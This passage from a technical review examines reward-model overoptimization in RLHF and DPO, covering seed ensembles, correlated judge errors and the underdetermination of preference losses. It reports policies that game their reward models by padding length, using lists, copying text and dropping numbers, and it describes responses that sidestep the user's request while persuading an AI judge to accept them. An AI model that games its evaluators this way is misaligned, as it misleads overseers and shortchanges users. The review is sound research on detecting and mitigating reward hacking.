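The growth of disagreement during PPO supports the same conclusion. When the policy maximized the mean score, the variance between the five reward models almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and still grew about 2.5-fold. Under the uncertainty-weighted objective with noisy labels and λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20 per cent. The reward models agreed fairly well on the policy's early answers but diverged on its later ones. The reward-model seed therefore matters more as optimization continues, so comparing reward models on ordinary answers understates its effect.

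Coste and colleagues also counted how often each ensemble's answer had a higher gold reward than the answer obtained with a single reward model. The table gives their results for uncertainty-weighted optimization with noisy labels and λ = 0.5. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the five single reward models.

| Reward-model size | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|
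| 7 million | 61.3 ± 1.4% | 59.0 ± 3.7% |
| 44 million | 58.2 ± 1.0% | 63.0 ± 3.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8 ± 0.8% | 63.1 ± 3.2% |

Because the ensemble's policy is the same in all five comparisons, the spread reflects differences between the single reward models. The spread is about three times as large for PPO as for best-of-n, even though the PPO figures average over three policy seeds, but it is only a few percentage points in either case. However, a win rate counts the prompts won and ignores the margins, so two reward models can have similar win rates even if one leads to much worse failures on a few prompts.

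The benefit of mean optimization was less certain. With 7-million-parameter reward models and PPO, its win rate was 50.8 ± 3.4 per cent, which is no better than chance. Coste and colleagues trained one set of five reward models in each condition, so the spreads don't show how the ensemble would have done with five new seeds.

The paper's sample answers show some of the behaviour behind the curves. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The best-of-n answer from a single reward model was short and added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model used for the PPO answer had learned to favour length regardless of content. They print only one answer per method, so readers can't tell whether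 all five reward models led to the same fault.

### Other open-model reproductions

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found the same rise and fall with a different model family. They used Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters for the policy and the reward model and 6.7 billion for the gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels. Under ordinary PPO, the gold-reward curve, averaged over three seeds, turned downwards.

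They also proposed an ensemble of their own that needs less compute, a single network with three output layers that uses the lowest of the three scores. It reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. They found that three separate models prevented overoptimization after three passes through the comparisons but not after one, so an ensemble's success depends on the training recipe as well as the number of seeds.

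Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, repeated runs with much less computation. Their reward models take as input a fixed numerical summary of each answer, which a language model computes once, and can be trained in seconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers reproduced the ensemble finding with groups of ten reward models, running each of 240 set-ups five times independently, for a total of 12,000 reward models. They therefore repeated the ensembles themselves, which Coste and colleagues had not done. But training these small models doesn't involve fine-tuning a language model, as it does for ordinary reward models, and the researchers tested them by selecting among ready-made answers, without training a policy.

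The closest later experiment that plots individual seeds is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi. They kept the 7-billion-parameter gold model but used a smaller, 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and collected comparisons for only 1,000 instructions in each round. They ran PPO for 6,000 steps, with eight seeds for nearly every method. In the first round, average gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero.

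Their plots also show that an average can hide failed runs. In one method, each new round started from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Average gold reward improved from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized strongly at the start did not recover.

Two features of the design make it harder to tell from these plots where the variation comes from. Wolf and colleagues appear to have rerun the whole pipeline for each seed, so the policy and reward-model seeds changed together. They also averaged gold reward within ranges of KL divergence. Runs that never moved 200 nats from the start are missing from the averages beyond that distance, so the right-hand end of the curve may describe only the seeds that drifted furthest.

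Later tests of ensembles have been less favourable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that worst-case optimization still overoptimized, as plain PPO did, in an AlpacaFarm test. They also measured how often a single reward model agreed with the gold model about answers that policies wrote during training. Agreement was 76 per cent for answers whose word choices were typical of the reward model's training data and 58 per cent for other answers. Reward models trained on the same data may all be unreliable on answers with less typical word choices, whatever their seeds.

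Wang and colleagues combined two reward models from different families and used the lower of the two scores. Average gold reward rose slightly, from 1.67 to 1.78, and the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.22. But separate judge models preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy on 61 per cent of prompts, compared with 67 per cent for the policy trained against a single reward model. With two seeds and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the drop in win rate is uncertain. Gold reward and win rate also moved in opposite directions, so the apparent benefit of an ensemble can depend on which model measures quality.

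The same experiment shows that the curve's shape doesn't always replicate. Best-of-n showed no rise and fall up to n = 256, or 4.5 nats, with any combination of policy and reward model that Wang and colleagues tried. Coste and colleagues covered a much wider range, and even they had trouble seeing a decline with clean labels.

Recent experiments still don't always repeat their seeds. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula that relates a policy's gold rating, averaged over its five best checkpoints, to policy size, judge size and judge type. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation across 16 configurations, but they caution that the fit isn't averaged over seeds and makes no predictions for new runs. Wang and colleagues trained three seeds of each reward model but used only one for each pairing in reinforcement learning. Their small spreads therefore measure how the policy varies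 against a fixed reward model. The spreads don't include variation from the reward-model seed, which changed the shape of the curve in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

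## Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from one pretrained network, so they could share any faults it had. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also repeated the pretraining with different seeds. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses but often picked different responses under optimization. They also shared some faults, and policies trained against different reward models developed the same undesirable behaviors.

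### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The Google researchers pretrained T5, a family of language models that turn one text into another, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed set the network's initial weights and the sample of documents it learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times with different reward-model seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. They released all 15 pretrained networks, so other groups can repeat the experiment without pretraining their own.

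The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work. In the helpfulness task, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons. In the third task, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model estimates whether the article supports the summary.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the small ones. Its score serves as the gold reward here, although it did not label the training data. As a second check, they prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare responses.

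### Equal accuracy and different choices

The table gives each group's average accuracy on held-out comparisons, with the standard deviation across all 25 reward models. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
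| TL;DR | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point within each group, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. They still agreed much more often than the 6 per cent expected from random choice.

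Larger reward models were more accurate, but they didn't agree with each other more. Agreement between models from different pretraining runs stayed near 40 per cent at every size, while agreement between models from the same run fell as size increased, so the reward-model seed mattered more in the larger models.

To test whether the different picks were equally good, Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each winner. With 3-billion-parameter reward models on TL;DR, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88, as scored by the reward model that chose them. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35.

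The gain was 76 per cent as large under reward models from other pretraining runs. This share is also 76 per cent at n = 2, and for the smaller sizes it drops by only two or three points between n = 2 and n = 64. Up to n = 64, which is only 3.2 nats, the disagreement acts like the independent noise that Gao and colleagues describe, and such noise doesn't make the curve turn down.

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation is 1 if two models give the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It fell during training, most of all under a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same seed. Coste and colleagues also saw disagreement grow during PPO.

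### Underspecification

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces reliably do well on data like the training data but behave differently from one another on other data. Many different scoring rules fit the training data, and the seed determines which one the network learns.

Suppose the better summary in nearly every training pair is both more complete and longer. A reward model that scores completeness and one that scores length will then predict the same winners and have the same accuracy. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. But a policy might produce a long summary that leaves out the main point, and only the model that scores length would rate it highly.

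This also suggests why the pretraining seed matters more than the reward-model seed. A reward model scores text using features learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly changes how much each feature affects the score. Two reward models built on the same pretrained network start with the same features, so they are more likely to learn similar rules.

### Ensembles by kind of seed

If reward models with different pretraining seeds make more varied errors, combining them should protect better against overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that shared a pretrained network.

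The usual loss leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary, so the lowest or median of five scores could be meaningless. To make the scores comparable, the researchers first added a small penalty on the square of r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected), which pulls each pair's scores towards a common zero.

In best-of-64 selection on TL;DR, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's on an average of 85.3 per cent of posts, as judged by the larger T5 model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3 per cent when the models shared a pretraining seed and 90.0 per cent when they didn't.

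The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows the gold reward on the helpfulness task for reward models with 220 million parameters. Both ensembles use the mean score.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five reward-model seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
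| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Each number comes from training to a fixed number of steps at one penalty strength, so each column is an overoptimization curve made from the end points of separate runs. All three curves rise and then fall. With a strong penalty, the kind of seed that varies makes little difference. With the weakest penalty, the ensemble with varied pretraining keeps most of its gain, while the other loses nearly all of it. The tables don't include the spread between policy seeds, but a difference of 1.2 is far larger than the variation between policy seeds that Wang and colleagues found in a different setup.

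The kind of seed could also affect whether a curve turned down. On TL;DR with 770 million parameters, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the gold reward from 1.66 to 1.56 for the ensemble with shared pretraining but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for the ensemble with varied pretraining.

PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' responses to those obtained with single reward models. On TL;DR, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did significantly better in best-of-64 than those with a shared seed, but in best-of-32 on the helpfulness task, the kind of ensemble made no significant difference. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was greater when measured by PaLM 2's judgments than by the larger T5 model's scores. A gold model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy can share its errors and therefore understate the decline in quality.

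### Exploits that survived a new pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies wrote. They trained one policy against each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds and another against the ensemble of all five, using the 770-million-parameter size. They tracked five features of the responses:

- On the helpfulness task, about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. The share rose to about 50 per cent for the ensemble's policy and for three of the five single-model policies.
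- On TL;DR, summaries grew much longer under every reward model, and their average length doubled under the ensemble.
- TL;DR summaries also copied longer passages from the post. Under the ensemble, the longest copied passage doubled in length, although people had shown only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries became much shorter under every reward model.
- News summaries also lost their numbers under every reward model, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

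The two kinds of ensemble also differed little on the news task. The researchers suggest that every reward model for this task gave high scores to short summaries, so all the policies learned the same simple strategy.

The lists are a weaker case because two of the five policies didn't adopt them to the same extent. The other four behaviours repeated even though each reward model came from a separate pretraining run.

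The same pretrained networks led to longer summaries when fine-tuned on human preferences and shorter ones when fine-tuned to check facts, which suggests that these changes came from the fine-tuning data and the task. The starting policy may also have contributed, since all the runs on a task began from the same one and it may have picked up some habits more easily than others.

An ensemble can't reveal errors in its reward models if they all give similar scores. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Optimization can push the policy toward responses for which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

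The gold reward can also fail to reflect these faults. It had risen to 2.04 for the same TL;DR policy whose summaries doubled in length. Either the longer summaries were better, or the larger T5 model also rewarded length too much.

### Errors that separate runs and errors that unite them

A reward model's error on a response can be written as c + uⱼ, where all reward models share c and uⱼ is specific to reward model j. The shared error makes overoptimization curves more repeatable across reward models, while the model-specific error makes them less repeatable.

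If a policy mainly exploits uⱼ, its responses will score well under its own reward model and worse under the others. Runs against different reward models will then diverge, and their curves may peak at different points. If the policies mainly exploit c, separate runs will tend to develop the same fault, and their curves will probably look alike. The TL;DR policies showed both effects. The reward models' rankings of the summaries became less consistent with each other, yet every policy's summaries grew longer.

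Averaging reduces the specific errors but not c. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement among the models doesn't reveal c either. If the specific errors uⱼ are independent of one another, the expected variance among J scores is (J − 1)/J times the variance of uⱼ. This variance doesn't depend on c, so five reward models can agree closely even when all of them are badly wrong.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can determine c. Suppose five reward models each give a list-style answer a score of 2. Its true quality could be 2 with no shared error, or 1 with a shared error of 1. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test with a known correct answer.

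*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests how well disagreement among models identifies errors, using five models that predict which of two responses a gold model would prefer. Their average prediction was right 92.0 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, compared with 59.4 per cent where they disagreed most. But a randomly chosen error had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Disagreement also gave almost no warning of the 8 per cent of predictions in the lowest-disagreement group that were wrong.

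High disagreement can also be misleading. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a network and training data and differed only in their small output layers. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of that variance could come from the arbitrary zero point of each model's scores, which doesn't affect which response the model scores higher.

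### How much evaluators' errors overlap

Recent studies have measured how much errors overlap between language models used as judges, which developers prompt or train to say which response is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) correlated the errors that judges made on the same comparisons. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the seed therefore changed many of the errors, though different models still had a fair number in common.

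A panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The table applies this formula to two panels from Hossain and colleagues and one from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
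| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were the most accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, and had the most strongly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, and the rate was higher for more accurate models.

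Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good judges will all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled items. These mistakes matter more when a judge makes few errors of its own. Difficult items could have a similar effect, but adjusting for difficulty barely changed the frontier judges' correlation on the main benchmark.

The choice of pretrained model also has a lasting effect on reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Llama and Gemma networks with the same preference data and settings. When asked for the greatest thing in one word, the Llama models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models favoured words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed with more data and had largely disappeared after about 100,000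 comparisons, but it persisted in a further test with Qwen. Reward models built on one family share this kind of error, but it differs between families, so whether it counts as part of c depends on which reward models are being compared.

Most of these measurements use fixed sets of responses, so they don't show which errors a policy would find. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), each of which checked responses against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then reviewed the criteria that each judge marked as newly met.

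On medical questions, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training against the weak judge. Against the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. When the weak-judge run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share started at nearly the same level and rose by nearly the same amount.

The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made almost the same mix of mistakes. The most common was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The policies seem to have exploited both judges in the same way, at different rates. However, GPT-5.4 classified the mistakes, and categories this broad could hide differences in what the policies wrote.

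Shared errors can even remove the downturn from an overoptimization curve. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate it. Policies trained against judges that gave only a score showed the usual overoptimization. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first reached very high gold rewards by producing formulaic responses that avoided the user's request and got the judge to accept this as appropriate.

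The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they shared its weakness. But the same responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. These policies would count as successes if they were evaluated only by the gold judge's scores.

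## Overoptimization in direct preference methods

Most of the experiments so far used a separate reward model to score the policy's responses. Direct preference methods drop that model and train the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Overoptimization still occurs, even though the policy can no longer search for responses that a reward model overrates. Judged quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, and later experiments with three seeds per setting found the same decline. The most likely cause is that preference pairs contain almost no information about the many responses they don't include.

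### How DPO learns from pairs

The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023. It starts from PPO's objective, the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities for prompt x so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

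r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. Apart from the Z(x) term, its implicit reward for a response is β times the log of how much more likely the response has become since training began. DPO puts this reward into the usual loss for reward models. The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, so the loss is −log σ(m), where

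m = β log[ π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ]

If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin m rises from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Other direct methods apply a different loss to the same margin, m. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses (m − 1)², which pulls the margin towards 1 from either side. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1. DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

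As with PPO, a smaller penalty strength β lets the policy move further from the reference model. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log ratios when β is 0.1, and a gap of 100 when β is 0.01. This β is different from the coefficient β in the fitted curves.

In direct methods, the policy is its own reward model, so a single seed sets the random choices for both. Coste and colleagues found that the reward-model seed affected their curves much more than the policy seed did. DPO results may therefore vary more between runs than PPO results with a fixed reward model.

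### Sixty-three settings, one run each

The main study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafael Rafailov, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR data. They used three objectives (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β at each size, for a total of 63 settings. Each run made one pass through the pairs, or about 720 training steps.

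The study uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward model. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the data set for 256 held-out posts. A win rate near 50 per cent from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between two policies could easily be sampling noise.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for all three objectives. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

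Rafailov and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that they ran each setting with only one seed because they had limited computing and money. They used what they had to cover more settings. The study therefore can't show how much a curve would change with a new seed.

It does offer some indirect evidence about run-to-run consistency. The points for fully trained policies come from separate runs, one for each β, as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, and they still form hump-shaped curves. Each curve has only seven points, though. A second set of plots adds four checkpoints from every run but no independent runs.

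### A hump but no particular formula

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula of Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, using win rates in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

A quadratic in KL is symmetric about its peak, so its poor fit suggests that win rates rise over a short range of KL and decline over a longer one. Both of the better-fitting formulas have this asymmetry.

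The data can't distinguish between the two better formulas because they are nearly identical around the peak. In the invented example below, both peak at a gain of 20 percentage points in win rate and have the same curvature there. The quadratic has a free constant, so it doesn't have to start at zero.

| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak's | Gain, PPO formula | Gain, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
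| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.5 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | −5.9 | −20.0 |

Between half and twice the peak distance, the formulas differ by at most 2.3 points, less than the standard error of one measured win rate. Telling them apart would take policies very near the start or far past the peak, or many more comparisons for each policy.

The data therefore support a lopsided hump, which many formulas could describe. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n is a quadratic in d with no constant term. As with *RePO*, the good fit of the PPO formula is not evidence that DPO and PPO fail in the same way.

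### Early peaks, model size and length

With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs. Win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. Each pair had appeared only once by then, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smaller models also tended to get worse after the first quarter.

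The training metrics would have given a developer little warning of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward picked the preferred response. For IPO, they found a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no better at predicting win rate.

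Model size strongly affected overoptimization. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further from their starting point than the larger ones, had low win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies declined less, and with IPO they declined little or not at all. So even within this study, not every setting produced a clear hump-shaped curve.

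Gao and colleagues had found that overoptimization was lower with larger reward models but differed little with policy size. The two results are compatible if overoptimization depends on the size of the reward model. A developer using PPO can enlarge the policy without changing the reward model, but in DPO they are the same network, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Response length accounts for part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each DPO policy's implicit reward was explained by response length. They found that length explained more in smaller models and in policies that had stayed closer to the starting model. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the starting model. But adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove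 the decline and may have made it worse, so the policies must also have been exploiting something else.

### Repeats with three seeds

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with three seeds per setting. They compared DPO with their variant, χPO, which adds a penalty that grows much faster than KL when a response becomes far more likely than it was at the start of training. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors over the three seeds.

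| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 56.5 ± 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 56.1 ± 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 48.0 ± 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9% | 50.6 ± 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5% | 52.8 ± 2.3% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 51.6 ± 0.8% |

DPO's decline is far larger than the differences between seeds. At β = 0.05, the win rate fell 18 points between one pass and four, with standard errors of about 2 points or less. Some of that fall may be overfitting from repeated passes. But in a run tracked every 250 steps, DPO peaked about halfway through the first pass, which fits the early peaks in the 2024 study.

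The peak varied more across seeds than the eventual decline did. Huang and colleagues describe DPO's early peak as high-variance. A standard error of 2.1 points over three seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points between single runs, and the standard error of 3.9 in the table corresponds to 6.8 points. Both standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three runs, and part of the spread is measurement error.

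Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2024 design more closely in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on TL;DR, plotted win rate against d and fitted the same kind of curve. In the 2024 study, people chose the preferred summaries and GPT-4 judged the policies, so some of the decline could have come from a difference in taste. Nguyen and colleagues ruled this out by using a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results.

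With a weak penalty of β = 0.01, most of the tested methods still overoptimized, including several designed to prevent it. These methods reached their best win rates after 30 to 40 per cent of the data. χPO was an exception. The curves over training show averages and standard errors for three seeds.

A result that varies little between seeds may still not hold under another measure of quality. Nguyen and colleagues compared plain DPO with a length-penalized version on Anthropic's dialogue data. The length-penalized version had a higher win rate than plain DPO when judged by a reward model (83.9 against 81.8 per cent), but a much lower one when judged by GPT-4 (58.0 against 71.1 per cent). The standard deviations over three seeds were 1 point or less, so a new seed would probably not have changed either ranking.

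### Responses that the pairs leave open

Unlike PPO, DPO never scores the policy's own responses during training, so its falling curve needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the curve falls because too many different policies can satisfy the DPO loss.

DPO's loss depends on the probabilities of two responses only through their ratio. In a hypothetical example, the starting policy gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.2 each and all other responses 0.6. Training might produce one policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, or another with 0.004, 0.001 and 0.995. The loss is the same for both because the preferred response is four times as likely as the rejected one, but the second policy almost always writes a response the data didn't cover.

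Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Rafailov and colleagues prove a version for whole data sets, showing that under mild conditions infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. There are so many more possible responses than comparisons that most directions of change in the policy don't affect the loss.

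They then tested the idea on a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible paths. The network first learned from three example paths and then from a single preference between two of them. In the second stage, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto a few paths that weren't in the data, and the probability of the two compared paths often fell.

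This toy experiment is also the only one in which the study repeats a run. Three further DPO runs with the same settings also drifted towards the unseen paths, but the amount of probability they put on those paths varied. The experiment doesn't show a loss of quality, because apart from the one stated preference, no path is better than another.

Huang and colleagues supply that missing step with a theoretical example. A starting policy gives one ordinary answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over n rare answers. The ordinary answer has a true reward of 0.5, one rare answer, A, has 1, and all the others have 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that gives the reward of 1 to another rare answer, B, instead of A. With n training pairs, there is roughly a 14 per cent chance that neither A nor B appears in the data, in which case both functions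 fit equally well. The table applies their formula with n = 1,000 to the case where training settles on the wrong function.

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary answer | Answer B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |

As the penalty weakens, true reward rises, peaks and then collapses, only because of a gap in the data. If training had settled on the true function instead, the policy at β = 0.05 would have given answer A 96 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0.98. The data do not favour either outcome, so in practice the result could depend on something as arbitrary as the seed.

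Several later papers identify the same cause. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes DPO-style problems as underspecified and shows that their zero-loss solutions include some where the probabilities of both responses fall to zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overoptimization to an implicit reward that doesn't fully account for unseen responses. The fall in both probabilities is well replicated, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 studies that report it.

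Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only later, so a falling probability doesn't always mean falling quality. Some movement away from the data seems to be part of how these methods work.

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy for DPO's underdetermination. They split its loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that keeps the policy near its starting point. The second part needs no labels, but DPO computes it only on the labelled responses. Their method also includes the unseen responses in this part, treating them as a single response whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. They report that this reduces the underdetermination and performs at least as well as DPO.

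### Drift as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation may be that the starting policy already writes sensible summaries, and any large enough change to it does damage, whatever the training signal. We could then infer little about preference data from the hump. If quality depended only on distance from the starting policy, policies at the same KL divergence from it should perform about equally well.

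Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this by training T5 policies with the IPO loss both offline and online. Offline training used a fixed set of pairs, while online training drew new pairs from the current policy and used a preference model trained on the fixed pairs to choose the winners. Win rates rose and then fell under both methods on all four data sets. But at the same KL divergence the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rates were higher on every data set.

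Distance alone therefore doesn't determine quality. The comparison even favoured the offline method, since Tang and colleagues pooled its results from many hyperparameter settings but used a single setting for the online method. Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods by KL matters less here, because the rival explanation is a claim about distance.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their method gives less weight to pairs that the current policy has become unlikely to generate. With a weak penalty, it kept the policy closer to its starting point than the other methods did and avoided the decline. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.1, it moved the policy further than the others did but still achieved the highest win rate.

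A weaker form of the drift explanation may still hold, in which very large departures from the starting policy always reduce quality. Many successful remedies do keep the policy closer to its starting point. With a weak penalty, Nguyen and colleagues' method acts much like early stopping, and the policy settles at about d = 5.5. A more decisive test would be to optimize policies directly for gold reward until they are equally far from the starting policy, then check whether their quality still falls.

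Tang and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest explanation based on missing data. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but on three of the four data sets it did little better than ordinary offline training. The possible exception was the Chatbot Arena data.

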